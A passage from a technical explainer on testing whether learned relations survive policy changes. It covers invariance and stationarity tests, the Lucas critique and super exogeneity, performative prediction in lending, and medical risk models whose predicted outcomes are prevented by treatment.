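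Pfister and colleagues' version assumes a linear relation with independent, normally distributed noise, and no feedback from the target to its own causes within the same time step. The hourly reactor log satisfies the feedback condition, but a log of daily averages doesn't, because the heater reacts to the same day's temperature. If hidden variables affect both the target and its predictors, the method guarantees only, under further assumptions, that the reported variables are direct or indirect causes of the target. If the target's own mechanism changes, Pfister and colleagues expect all subsets to fail and the method to report nothing. An empty report can therefore mean that too little varied or that the world changed. To tell which, the engineer has to check whether the subsets passed or failed.

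### A stationarity test for logged decisions

Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, use existing records from many people or machines to test whether the optimal Q-function changes over time. This function gives the total discounted reward expected from taking a given action in a given state and acting optimally afterwards. Their test allows both the policy and the state distribution to vary over time.

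For each candidate date, the test estimates this function from the data before that date and again from the data after it, and measures the difference. It then takes the largest difference over all dates, giving less weight to dates near either end of the record. The test simulates the random variation in the estimates to find how large that maximum would be if nothing had changed.

In simulations, 25 or 100 subjects each made 100 binary decisions by coin toss, and either the rewards or the transitions changed around the fiftieth decision. The test kept its false-alarm rate near the intended 5%. It detected abrupt changes more easily than gradual ones, and its power rose with the number of subjects. In a second simulation, 200 subjects followed a policy that a program updated every 25 steps, while the effect of the actions reversed about every 50 steps. Training the policy only on data since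 the last detected change earned much more reward than training on all the data, and about as much as training with the true change times known.

The test looks for changes in the optimal Q-function, which depends on rewards as well as transitions, and this limits its use for checking a world model. If the price of the jacket's heat rises, the optimal Q-function changes and the test may raise an alarm even though *a* and *b* have not changed. The test also misses any change in the transitions that leaves the Q-function the same. Li and colleagues left a test of the transition and reward functions to future research, and Wang, Shi and Wu later proposed a model-based one in *A Robust Test for the Stationarity Assumption in Sequential Decision Making* (2023). Li and colleagues also assume that the policy behind the records depends only on the recorded state, which excludes the owner who looks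 out of the window.

Their main application shows how hard it can be to interpret a detected change. A phone app prompts medical interns to be more active, and Li and colleagues report that accounting for change over time led to about 100 extra steps per person per day in some specialties. They expect change partly because interns may get used to the prompts and respond less. That would be a policy-induced shift, because the earlier prompts caused it. If the recorded state included the number of recent prompts, the relation might be stable.

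### Separating input shifts from changes in the relation

WATCH, the monitoring method of Prinster and colleagues, divides the data into inputs and outcomes. For a world model, the inputs would be the state and action, and the outcome would be the next state. After the inputs shift, the method applies importance weights before it ranks a new prediction error among the earlier ones. The weights come from a classifier trained to tell old inputs from recent ones. The method tests the joint hypothesis that the relation between inputs and outcome has not changed and that the weights are accurate.

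A second monitor tracks only the inputs. Prinster and colleagues combine the two as follows:

| Input monitor | Main monitor | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | Mild input shift, no action needed |
| Alarm | Alarm | Input shift too large to correct for |
| No alarm | Alarm | The relation between inputs and outcome has changed |

They tested this on real data sets with artificial shifts. In medical spending data, they introduced a harmless input shift after the 500th of 3,000 test cases. Ordinary conformal monitoring raised an unnecessary alarm, and WATCH didn't. When they changed the relation between inputs and outcomes in three data sets, WATCH took an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases to detect the change, compared with 537, 603 and 803 for a method that tracks how often the model's prediction intervals miss the outcome. Ordinary conformal monitoring was about as fast as WATCH,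 so the weighting reduced false alarms without slowing detection.

The guarantee doesn't carry over to the reactor. It requires each new case to be independent of the order of the earlier ones, given their values. Prinster and colleagues added this condition after finding that their original theorem was false without it. In the reactor, the next temperature depends on the latest one, so the order matters. The weighting also requires the old and new inputs to overlap. Without probes, the old inputs, logged at a gain of 1, all lie on the line u = −x, and the new ones, at a gain of 0.8, all lie on u = −0.8x, so no weighting of the old records can represent the new ones.

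The diagnosis can also be wrong when the policy and the world change together, because both monitors may raise an alarm and the engineer will read this as a large input shift. Feedback can cause the same error even if the policy doesn't change. When *a* drifts from 1.4 to 1.6 at a gain of 1, the relation changes, but the temperature, which is one of the next hour's inputs, also starts to vary more. Both monitors would eventually raise an alarm, and an engineer using the table would attribute a change in the reactor to its inputs. The diagnosis is more reliable where one outcome doesn't influence the next input, as when unrelated patients arrive one after another.

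## What have economists found when testing whether relations survive policy changes?

People may respond differently to the same tax cut or interest rate depending on the policy behind it, because they act on what they expect to happen next, whereas a reactor responds to a given heat input in the same way whichever controller chose it. Economists have therefore spent decades testing whether the relations they estimate still hold after a policy changes.

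### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that an economic model fitted to past data describes decisions that people base on forecasts, and that those forecasts depend on government policy. A change of policy therefore changes the fitted relation, even if people want the same things as before.

Farmer (2002), in *Why Does Data Reject the Lucas Critique?*, illustrates this with a model of prices and money. With illustrative numbers, it reads

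price = 0.5 × (price people expect next year) + 0.5 × money

where both quantities are percentages above their usual levels. The central bank's policy determines how long a change in the money supply lasts, and μ is the share of this year's deviation that remains next year. If people know μ and forecast accordingly, the result is

price = 0.5/(1 − 0.5μ) × money

At μ = 0.5, a 10% rise in money raises prices by 6.7%. If the central bank switches to μ = 0.9, the same rise raises them by 9.1%, because people expect it to last longer. An analyst who estimated the relation under the old policy would predict too little inflation, even though both 0.5 coefficients in the first equation are unchanged.

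### Super exogeneity

Let *g* be a variable that the government controls, ḡ the value that people expected, and *y* an outcome such as spending. Suppose that

y = β ḡ + γ (g − ḡ) + noise

so an expected rise of one unit in *g* raises *y* by β and a surprise raises it by γ. (In Sargent's account of inflation, β is zero.) Rearranged, this is

y = γ g + (β − γ) ḡ + noise

While ḡ is constant, a regression of *y* on *g* finds the slope γ, and the second term becomes part of the intercept. With β = 1 and γ = 2, the analyst predicts that a permanent one-unit rise in *g* will raise *y* by 2, but *y* is only 1 higher once people expect the new level. Random probes wouldn't expose this mistake because people can't anticipate them, so the probes measure only γ.

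If β equals γ, expectations drop out of the relation, and it holds when the average of *g* moves. Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard introduced the term "super exogeneity" for this property in 1983. A policy variable is super exogenous for a relation if an analyst can estimate the relation without modelling how the variable is set, and the relation keeps its coefficients when that process changes. Hendry and Santos stress in *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity* (2010) that the property applies only to a stated class of policy changes, because no relation can be invariant to every possible change.

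### How the tests work

The invariance test described for the reactor requires someone to supply the date of the suspected change. Economists instead look for changes in the policy variable itself, then test whether those changes help predict the outcome in a relation that already includes the policy variable.

In *Testing Super Exogeneity and Invariance in Regression Models*, Engle and Hendry (1990) first model the policy variable *g*, usually from its own past and other economic data. This model gives an expected value ḡ, a surprise g − ḡ, and an estimated variance. They then add the surprise, the square of ḡ, the variance, and the product of ḡ and the variance to the relation for *y*. If the response to policy depends on how high or how volatile people expect the policy variable to be, these terms improve the fit. If they don't, the data are consistent with super exogeneity. The test needs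 a policy variable whose mean or variance has changed, since otherwise the added terms contain almost no new information.

Hendry and Santos automate the search for such changes with "impulse indicators", variables that equal 1 in a single period and 0 in all others:

1. The analyst creates an indicator for every period and adds half of them to the model of the policy variable, keeping those that are statistically significant.
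2. She does the same with the other half, then combines the indicators that survived and selects again. What remains marks the periods when the policy variable departed from its usual behaviour.
3. She adds these indicators to the relation for *y* and tests whether they are jointly zero.

The researcher doesn't have to know when the policy changed, in which direction or by how much. Some indicators survive by chance, about one in a series of 100 periods at a 1% threshold, but this does little harm. In simulations with more than 100 periods, the test's false-alarm rate stayed close to the intended rate, even when the policy variable's mean or variance changed greatly. With 50 periods and a 1% threshold, no indicator survived in about half of the runs. The test can't reject anything in those runs, so its false-alarm rate fell to about half the intended rate.

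### What the tests found

Much of this work concerns the demand for money, or how much cash and bank deposits people want to hold given their income, prices and interest rates. Farmer describes a 1992 study in which Carlo Favero and Hendry found that the process governing the money supply had changed, yet a money demand equation with constant coefficients fitted the whole period. The equation included expected inflation, so they reasoned that its coefficients should have changed too if people forecast rationally. According to Farmer, a 1995 survey by Neil Ericsson and John Irons found that many other studies using super exogeneity tests had similar results.

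Hendry and Santos applied their test to British quarterly data from 1964 to 1989. Their equation explains M1, a narrow measure of money, by total spending, inflation and an interest rate. At a 1% threshold, ten indicators remained in the models of these three variables, and adding them to the money demand equation did not significantly improve it. At 2.5%, 37 indicators remained and the test just rejected super exogeneity at the 5% level. Hendry and Santos suspect that the rejection is partly due to the few observations left after estimating so many coefficients. They conclude that money demand depends at most slightly on the other processes.

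Karimova, Simsek and Orhan (2020), in *Policy implications of the Lucas Critique empirically tested*, reached the opposite conclusion using US quarterly data for 1990 to 2015. They represented quantitative easing, the Federal Reserve's large purchases of bonds, with a single indicator that equals 0 until the fourth quarter of 2008 and 1 afterwards. The indicator was significant in their models of wealth, GDP and the Treasury bill rate, and also in the money demand equation, so they rejected super exogeneity.

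This evidence is weak. In the money demand equation, the indicator's t-statistic was 1.80, significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. The indicator only lets average growth in money demand shift (by about 0.1 percentage points a quarter) and leaves the responses to income and interest rates fixed. It also starts just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, so it would pick up any direct effect of the financial crisis on how much money people wanted to hold. Karimova and colleagues ran a separate stability test and found the equation stable over the whole period.

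### Changes that leave the average unaltered

If the tests have little power, a long list of studies that found no shift means less than it seems to. Some changes are hard to detect because they don't move any variable's average. Hendry and Santos simulated two variables that depend on each other's past values. The first followed

x₁' = 1 + 0.7 x₁ + 0.2 x₂ + noise

for 75 periods and then

x₁' = 2 + 0.5 x₁ − 0.2 x₂ + noise

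while the equation for x₂ changed as drastically. At the averages of 3.75 and 0.625, both versions predict 3.75. Since the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.01, the variables never move far from those averages, and the two versions' predictions for x₁ typically differ by about 0.6 of the noise's standard deviation. The Chow test, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, detected the change less than 15% of the time. When they instead changed only the intercepts, from 1 to 1.05 and 0.95, every prediction was off by five standard deviations, and the test almost always detected the change, even if it lasted a single period.

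Hendry and Mizon warn in *Reformulating Empirical Macro-econometric Modelling* that after an undetected change in a relation, the estimated effects of a policy can be wrong in size and even in sign. Hendry and Santos recommend also estimating the relation on recent data alone, which works if enough periods have passed since the change.

They designed a test to detect shifts in the policy variable's average, because policy changes often cause them. To measure its power, they simulated 100 periods of a relation in which γ is 2 and β is smaller, with a shift in the last 20 periods. The table compares their test with one that uses the true dates of the shift, which an analyst would rarely know. Both have a nominal false-alarm rate of 2.5%.

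| Shift in the policy variable's average, in standard deviations | β = 1, dates unknown | β = 1, dates known | β = 1.75, dates unknown | β = 1.75, dates known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 99% | 2% | 8% |
| 2 | 10% | 100% | 3% | 25% |
| 3 | 72% | 100% | 11% | 38% |
| 4 | 99% | 100% | 42% | 43% |

When the date of a policy change is unknown, the test detects a shift of one standard deviation no more often than it raises a false alarm, even when the expected effect of policy is only half the surprise effect. An analyst who knows the date from the historical record should therefore use it.

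### Unequal noise and small samples

In *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond working paper, Lubik and Surico (2006) argue that many studies missed real shifts because their tests assumed that the noise had the same variance before and after the policy change. The standard Chow test of coefficients makes this assumption, as does the super exogeneity test built on it.

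In one simulated economy, people forecast rationally, so the Lucas critique holds by construction. Partway through, the central bank starts to respond more strongly to inflation, eventually raising interest rates by 1.5 points instead of 0.4 for each point of inflation. It also responds more strongly to output and adjusts rates more gradually, but nothing outside its policy rule changes. Even so, the noise in a fitted inflation equation falls from a standard deviation of 1.55 to 0.65. The ordinary stability test compares all errors with the average noise of both periods, so an error in the quieter period counts for only about a quarter of what it would if compared with that period's own noise.

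The correction rescales each period's data by that period's noise. The table shows how often each version of the super exogeneity test, with a 5% false-alarm rate, rejected the false hypothesis that the equations had stayed the same.

| Simulated case | Output equation, ordinary test | Output equation, corrected | Inflation equation, ordinary test | Inflation equation, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
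| Response rises from 0.4 to 1.5, with 82 quarters before and 61 after | 2% | 11% | 9% | 46% |
| Same change, 150 quarters before and after | 3% | 11% | 15% | 76% |
| Response rises from 1.5 to 2.5, original sample sizes | 6% | 11% | 21% | 23% |

The correction helps a lot with the inflation equation when the policy change is large, but hardly at all when it is smaller. Even with twice the data, the corrected test nearly always misses the change in the output equation. One explanation Lubik and Surico consider is that the policy change affects that equation only slightly.

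They then tested the same kinds of equations on US data from 1960 to 2005. The ordinary test detected no break in the output or inflation equation, but a corrected test detected breaks in both and in the interest rate equation. They dated the breaks to 1980 for interest rates, 1981 for inflation and 1983 for output, which fits the Federal Reserve's turn to a stricter policy under Paul Volcker.

A break near those dates could also have come from a change in the world, such as smaller economic shocks. To tell the two apart, Lubik and Surico simulated both. The policy change cut the persistence of inflation (how much of a rise carries over into later quarters) from 0.69 to 0.29. With smaller shocks and a constant policy, persistence stayed at about 0.3. Since the persistence of actual US inflation fell, they favour the policy explanation. Their argument depends on how accurate their model of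 the economy is, but it shows how a model can help separate the effects of a policy change from those of outside changes when nobody can rerun the old policy.

### Why a relation might really survive

Defenders of the tests can point out that people needn't forecast as Lucas assumed. Hendry and Mizon argue that after an unforeseen shift, forecasts from a model fitted to earlier data can be wrong in the same direction period after period. Someone who expects the next value to equal the latest one is wrong once and then catches up, so such a rule can be sensible when shifts are frequent. If people in the money example expect next year's price to equal this year's, then price = 0.5 × price + 0.5 × money, so prices rise by as much as money whatever the value of μ. The relation then survives any change in μ, as long as people keep using the rule.

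Hendry and Santos don't think their British result contradicts the theory that people look ahead when deciding how much money to hold.

Farmer offers another explanation, in which people still forecast rationally. If the weight on the expected price, multiplied by μ, exceeds 1, many price paths are consistent with rational forecasts. The equation that links next year's price to this year's price and money then doesn't contain μ, so a change in μ that keeps the product above 1 doesn't change the equation's coefficients. Farmer therefore rejects Favero and Hendry's conclusion that people don't forecast rationally, though he notes that others have found the tests weak in small samples.

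Both explanations fit the money demand results, and so does low power. The tests usually detect large shifts in the average of a policy variable if the relation depends on them strongly, so a failure to reject is most informative about those shifts. It is much weaker evidence about small shifts or about changes in how strongly people respond. The American and British results also concern different relations, so money demand could have stayed stable in one country while the equations for inflation and output shifted in the other.

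### The range of policies actually tried

Past policy changes can test a relation only under the policies that governments have tried. The Federal Reserve's target for its main interest rate was 5.25% in September 2007 and between 0 and 0.25% in December 2008. By 2015 its balance sheet had grown to about five times its 2007 size. A money demand equation that had passed every test on data from 1990 to 2007 would not have been tested at rates near zero or during bond purchases on that scale.

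The kind of change matters as well as its size. In Sargent's account of inflation, surprise changes don't reveal β. To learn it, a central bank has to change its rule and keep the new one long enough for people to expect it. Similarly, a company that tests a pricing program with small random discounts can learn how customers respond to an unexpected discount, but not what they will do once they have learned to wait for one.

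## What changes when predictions alter the outcomes they predict?

People can react to a prediction as well as to a policy. If a bank predicts that an applicant will default and therefore charges her a high interest rate, the rate makes default more likely, and the bank's records then seem to confirm the prediction. A traffic app that predicts a clear road sends drivers there and congests it. In both cases, the data an engineer would use to test the model include the effects of its predictions.

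### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave machine learning a framework for such cases. If θ stands for a model's parameters, D(θ) is the probability distribution of the data that result from deploying that model. They call D the distribution map, and assume that deploying the same model at two different times leads to the same distribution. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

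PR(θ) = E[ loss(Z; θ) ], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that the stable model's deployment produces. As in a self-confirming equilibrium, the data produced under a stable model therefore give no reason to replace it.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which one can turn into a small lending example. Half of all applicants have steady jobs (X = +1) and half don't (X = −1). The model predicts that an applicant will repay with probability 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is

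1/2 + (0.2 + 0.2θ) X

The first 0.2 is the effect of having a job. The term 0.2θ is the effect of the score itself, because a good score gets the borrower a cheaper loan. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for repayment, 0 for default).

| Deployed θ | Predicted repayment, steady job | Actual repayment, steady job | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% | 0.250 |
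| 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| 1/3 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 80% | 0.200 |

The stable model has θ = 0.25. Its predictions match the outcomes exactly in both groups, so refitting it to the data it generates changes nothing. The optimal model has θ = 1/3 and is overconfident by 6.7 percentage points, but its loss is lower because its more extreme scores also make the outcomes more extreme and therefore easier to predict. The lower loss comes partly from giving worse scores to applicants without steady jobs, whose repayment rate falls from 25% to 23.3%.

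The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the two ways to lower performative risk as learning, which fits the existing data better, and steering, which moves the data to where prediction is easier. Replacing the stable model with the optimal one raises the loss on the existing data from 0.188 to 0.194, but the resulting shift in the data then lowers the loss by 0.011. An engineer who compares the two models on the existing data will therefore reject the optimal one, even though its performative risk is lower.

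### What a calibration test misses

A calibration test checks whether 75% of the applicants with a predicted probability of 75% repay. The stable model passes it with any amount of data. The test can't show how much of the difference between the two groups came from the scores, because several different worlds produce the same log:

| Repayment with a steady job if every score is 50% | Repayment with a steady job under the stable model | Share of the gap between groups due to the model | Best θ up to 0.5 | Its performative risk |
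|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | none | 0.25 | 0.188 |
| 70% | 75% | 20% | 1/3 | 0.183 |
| 60% | 75% | 60% | 0.5 | 0.100 |

In all three worlds, the stable model has θ = 0.25, and 75% of applicants with steady jobs repay, compared with 25% of the others. In the last world, the scores create most of this gap, and the lender could reduce its loss by almost half by making the scores even more extreme.

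Passing a calibration test is also less of an achievement when predictions affect outcomes. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that if an outcome depends continuously on a public forecast, at least one forecast will come true after it is published. Suppose a road would be 80% full if the app predicted an empty road, and each additional point of predicted traffic reduces real traffic by 0.6 points. A forecast of 50% then comes true, since 80 − 0.6 × 50 = 50. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that an efficient method can always predict social events accurately, however the predictions influence the data. He also shows that the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

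### When repeated retraining settles

Many companies deal with shifting data by refitting their models to the latest records. In the lending example, each refit changes θ to 0.2 + 0.2θ. A lender who starts by giving everyone a score of 50% (θ = 0) gets θ = 0.2 from the first refit, then 0.24, 0.248 and 0.2496, approaching the stable value of 0.25.

Perdomo and colleagues prove when this happens in general. They call a distribution map ε-sensitive if changing the parameters by some distance shifts the distribution by at most ε times that distance. The measure of the shift is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance over which one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Retraining converges to a unique stable model if

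ε < γ / β

where γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum as the parameters change, and β is a limit on how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data change. The proof follows one round of retraining. If two models differ by some distance, their data differ by at most ε times that distance, so the slopes of the average loss differ by at most εβ times it. Because the loss curves by at least γ, the refitted models differ by at most εβ/γ times the original distance. If this factor is below 1, every round brings the models closer together. In the lending example, γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.2, so each refit cuts the distance to the stable model to a fifth.

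If any of the theorem's conditions fails, retraining may never settle. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) gives an example that can be read as a trader who moves the market. Without his trades, an asset costs 0.5 more than it is worth. Buying a unit raises the price by 1 for that round, and selling a unit lowers it by 1. He can trade at most one unit per round, and each round he picks the trade that would have been best at the last price. He first sells one unit, which puts the price 0.5 below the asset's value. He then buys one unit, which puts it 1.5 above, and he alternates between the two trades forever.

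This trader also has a stable choice, selling half a unit, but the price then equals the asset's value and he earns nothing. The optimal choice is to sell a quarter of a unit at a price 0.25 above the value, for a profit of about 0.06. Izzo and colleagues' algorithm searches for this kind of optimum. It estimates from successive deployments how the data change with the model's parameters, and includes that effect in each update. The form of the distribution must be known, for example a normal distribution whose mean depends on the model in an unknown way.

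Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal models can't be far apart when the loss is strongly curved and the data respond weakly. In the lending example, with θ between 0 and 0.5, their bound is 0.2 and the actual distance is 0.083. With a stronger response, the bound becomes useless. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems with a strongly curved loss in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk. Without a convex loss, a stable model may not exist. In a counterexample from *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), where losses lie between 0 and 1, even if a lender picks its model at random from a mixture, some other model always does better on the resulting data by at least 0.25.

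Engineers still often aim for stability because they can check it. They collect data under the deployed model, refit, and see whether the refitted model does better on that data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives this as a reason to prefer stability and adds that the main algorithms require only retraining. Engineers can't check optimality this way, because data from one deployment generally contain no information about how another model would perform once deployed.

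### A world that also changes by itself

The distribution map assumes that only the model changes the data. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, add an outside process. If somebody deploys θ in round *t*, the data follow

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t

P_t is a distribution that the model doesn't influence and that may differ from round to round. Its weight is α_t. An exogenous change is a change in P_t.

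Suppose a quarter of the lender's applicants come from a region where its scores have no effect, and 75% of the applicants there with steady jobs repay. The stable model still has θ = 0.25. If the local economy then changes and this repayment rate rises to 92%, the stable value of θ becomes 0.3, and successive refits move the lender's θ from 0.25 to 0.2925 and then to 0.2989.

Retraining tracks the stable model under a weaker condition than before,

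ε < γ / ((1 − α_min) β)

where α_min is the smallest weight that the outside process ever has. If that weight never falls below one half, retraining tolerates twice the sensitivity, because at least half the data don't respond to the model.

There is no longer a single model to converge to, so Lee and Zrnic bound the regret, which is the total extra loss compared with using each round's own stable model. For retraining, they prove

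regret ≤ L/(1 − r) × (initial distance from the stable model + total distance the stable model moves)

where r = (1 − α_min)εβ/γ, and L limits how fast the performative risk changes with the parameters. If the outside process stops changing, the regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. If the stable model jumps by a similar distance every round, the bound grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the lender may lose a constant amount each time.

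The paper's best general bound on regret against the optimal models grows with *d*√T × (1 + total distance the optimum moves), where *d* is the number of parameters and *T* the number of rounds. The bound requires the performative risk to be convex. The algorithm splits the population in half, deploys a slightly different model to each half, and moves the parameters towards the model with the lower loss.

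Lee and Zrnic tested retraining on credit records of 30,000 people, with simulated applicants who changed some of their features to improve their scores. When the outside process changed at random every round, regret was lower if the weight on that process shrank faster. Keeping the weight high for longer lowered regret when the process stayed constant. Both results agree with the theory, but the simulation used the theory's own mixture formula.

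Their analysis takes the weights α_t as given and includes no method for estimating them. The lending example shows why estimating them is hard. Suppose the lender scores half of its applicants with θ = 0.2 and the other half with θ = 0.3. Repayment among applicants with steady jobs will be 1.5 percentage points higher in the second half, so the average response strength is 0.15. This would happen if everyone responded with a strength of 0.15, but also if a quarter of applicants ignored the scores and the rest responded with a strength of 0.2.

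The combined figure is enough to choose the next model, but the lender needs the separate numbers to predict what will happen if more applicants come from the unresponsive region. Even the combined figure takes about 15,000 applicants in each half to bring the standard error down to a third of the difference. If the lender repeats the comparison every month and the response strength stays the same, any change in what remains after subtracting the response must come from outside.

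### Checkerboard detection

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) addresses the simpler question of whether predictions affect the data at all. Its detector, CB-PDD, tests this by alternating the predictions on a schedule, as an engineer might alternate a reactor's gain.

1. For a period, the detector replaces the model's predictions with a pattern. It divides the range of one feature into bands and predicts opposite classes for neighbouring bands. After a fixed number of cases, called a trial, it swaps the predictions.
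2. In each trial, it compares the first cases with the last ones. For each class, it measures how much the share of correct predictions rose or fell, and does the same for incorrect predictions.
3. It collects these changes from all trials into two groups, one for correct and one for incorrect predictions, and compares the groups with a Mann-Whitney test. This test ranks all the values together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. If the p-value is below the significance level, the detector reports a performative shift.

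Suppose the feature is income, and the lender approves only high earners during one trial and only low earners during the next. If approval attracts similar applicants, the approved group will become more common among applicants during each trial, and the trend will reverse after each swap. A trend with an outside cause is unlikely to reverse on the same schedule.

Gower-Winter and colleagues ran each setting 50 times on simulated streams of 100,000 cases, with trials of 1,000 cases, comparison windows of 100 and a significance level of 0.01. In most experiments, every correct prediction made similar cases slightly more likely to appear. Stronger effects and longer trials raised the detection rate. In one test, only one of the two classes reacted to predictions. The detector found the strongest effects in 94% to 96% of runs, a medium one in 72%, and the weakest in 10%, which was the same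 as its false-alarm rate in that test.

Across all experiments, the detector raised false alarms in 0% to 20% of runs. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider this low, but a test at the 0.01 level should raise them in about 1%. Part of the excess may arise because the Mann-Whitney test assumes independent groups. In any window, the shares of correct and incorrect predictions add up to one, so each value in one group is the negative of a value in the other. This dependence alone would raise the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 7%, and the detector runs a separate test for each class, which can raise it further.

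Statistical power drops quickly when a working model handles some of the cases. The next table shows results for a simple classifier that predicts one class above zero and the other below, so its own predictions also affect the outcomes.

| Share of cases that the classifier handles | Detection rate, wide bands | Detection rate, bands half as wide |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 58% | 100% |
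| 50% | 4% | 12% |
| 99% | 2% | 0% |

The classifier soon changes the data so that nearly all the cases on each side of zero belong to the class it predicts there. The data then stop changing, so the detector has no change to measure, even though the predictions caused the whole pattern. With a classifier that guessed at random, and so had no such effect, the detector could lose about 75% of the cases before its power fell much.

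Gower-Winter and colleagues also moved the simulated clusters abruptly or gradually, independently of the predictions. The false-alarm rate stayed low, but power fell sharply when there was more than one abrupt change per trial. Gradual drift could also mislead the detector if a cluster crossed from one band to another within a trial. For comparison, they ran ADWIN, a standard drift detector that monitors the features. Paired with the threshold classifier, ADWIN detected all but the weakest performative shifts, more reliably than CB-PDD, but it can't distinguish them from outside changes. DDM, which monitors a model's error rate, detected none of the performative shifts, because feedback of this kind doesn't raise the error.

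No public data set has a confirmed performative shift, so the detector was tested on three real data sets with simulated effects added. It worked almost perfectly on the water quality and loan data, except for the weakest effect. It found nothing in the credit card records, where only 0.172% of cases were fraudulent, so a window of 100 cases usually contained no fraud.

The pattern also greatly reduces accuracy. Over two successive trials, each band receives both possible predictions, so about half the predictions are wrong whatever the data. A lender would have to approve people it expects to default and refuse people it expects to repay. Gower-Winter and colleagues say that where this is infeasible or unethical, someone will need to develop another method.

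### What recorded predictions can show

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study what an analyst can learn without such an experiment. They fit a second model that predicts a person's outcome from their features and the prediction they received. The goal is to estimate the average outcome for someone with features *x* if the system had predicted ŷ. This relation stays the same when the predictor changes, as the transition mechanism does when a controller changes.

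Companies therefore need to record their predictions. Suppose that, without this record, an analyst has only features and outcomes, and the outcome moves by a fraction *s* of any change in the prediction. When a new predictor replaces the old one, the average squared error of a model fitted under the old predictor rises by *s*² times the average squared difference between the two sets of predictions. If *s* = 0.5 and the predictions typically differ by 0.2, the increase is 0.01.

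Even with recorded predictions, an analyst cannot separate the effect of the predictions from that of the features if the predictor is a fixed function of the features and the analyst knows nothing more. In the lending log, every applicant with a steady job has a score of 75%, so no analysis can separate the effect of the job from that of the score. The heater at a fixed gain has the same problem. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three conditions under which an analyst can separate the effects.

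Random variation in the predictions is the most reliable way to estimate how strongly outcomes respond to them. If the lender added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the stable model's scores, a regression on 10,000 applicants would estimate the response strength of 0.2 with a standard error of about 0.04. The average loss would rise from 0.188 to about 0.194, far less than under a checkerboard. Some companies already randomize predictions to protect privacy, but lenders can't assign interest rates at random under current regulation. The estimates also cover only scores that applicants of each kind had some chance of receiving.

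Another condition is that the predictor is more complex than the true effect of the features. Suppose income's direct effect on outcomes is linear, but the predictor also uses the square of income. Any curve in the relationship between income and outcomes must then come from the predictions. This inference requires knowing that the direct effect is linear. If it is curved, the analyst will mistake that curve for an effect of the predictions.

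Analysts can also estimate how a prediction affects the outcome when predictions take only a few values. If a bank classifies applicants as high or low risk, those just above and just below the cutoff are nearly identical but receive different treatment, so a jump in repayment at the cutoff is an effect of the classification. This estimate applies near the cutoff. To extend it to other applicants, the analyst has to assume that the effects of the features and the prediction add up. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, a later evaluation of Wisconsin's early warning system for school dropout used predictions as inputs in this way to test for performativity. If the warnings work, a high predicted risk should itself reduce dropout.

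Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the approach on census data with simulated performative effects and 200,000 training cases. With a fixed linear predictor, including the predictions worsened the results, because the second model attributed the entire outcome to them and failed when the predictor changed. With noisy, more complicated or rounded predictions, the second model did as well as one trained directly on data from the new predictor, and even a little noise was enough. Errors grew with the distance between the old and new predictors, so the researchers recommend changing a deployed model in small steps.

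All of this assumes that predictions don't change people's features, so it doesn't cover applicants who open extra credit lines to improve their scores. It also assumes that a prediction about one person doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. If a bank approves loans for a few more shops in a town, each may do well, but if it approves all of them, they compete for the same customers. Records from the first situation would then overstate how many shops would repay in the second.

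## How can a medical risk model be monitored when treatment prevents the predicted outcome?

Doctors often want a risk prediction so that they can prevent the outcome it predicts. Suppose a hospital's model estimates each patient's risk of an unplanned readmission within 30 days if nobody follows up after discharge. It correctly gives 200 of every 1,000 patients a risk of 40% and the other 800 a risk of 10%. Clinicians follow up with everyone in the 40% group, and only 10% of that group are readmitted. The model seems to overstate their risk fourfold, although 40% is still the correct estimate of their risk without follow-up.

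The model also seems to rank patients badly. Hospitals often measure ranking by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the event received a higher score than one who didn't, with ties counting half. Without follow-up, the AUC would be 0.68. With follow-up, both groups are readmitted at the same rate and the AUC is 0.5, no better than random scores, even though follow-up prevented 60 of 160 readmissions. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect for models that predict septic shock, and warns that clinicians may lose trust in a model that is helping patients.

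Treatment can also hide a real error. Suppose the risk of readmission without follow-up at that score has doubled from 40% to 80%, and clinicians follow up two thirds of the patients. If follow-up still prevents three in four readmissions, a third of the patients return at a rate of 80% and two thirds at 20%, which averages 40%. The forecast of 40% then matches the log, even though it is half the actual risk without follow-up.

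### Why dropping or reweighting patients fails

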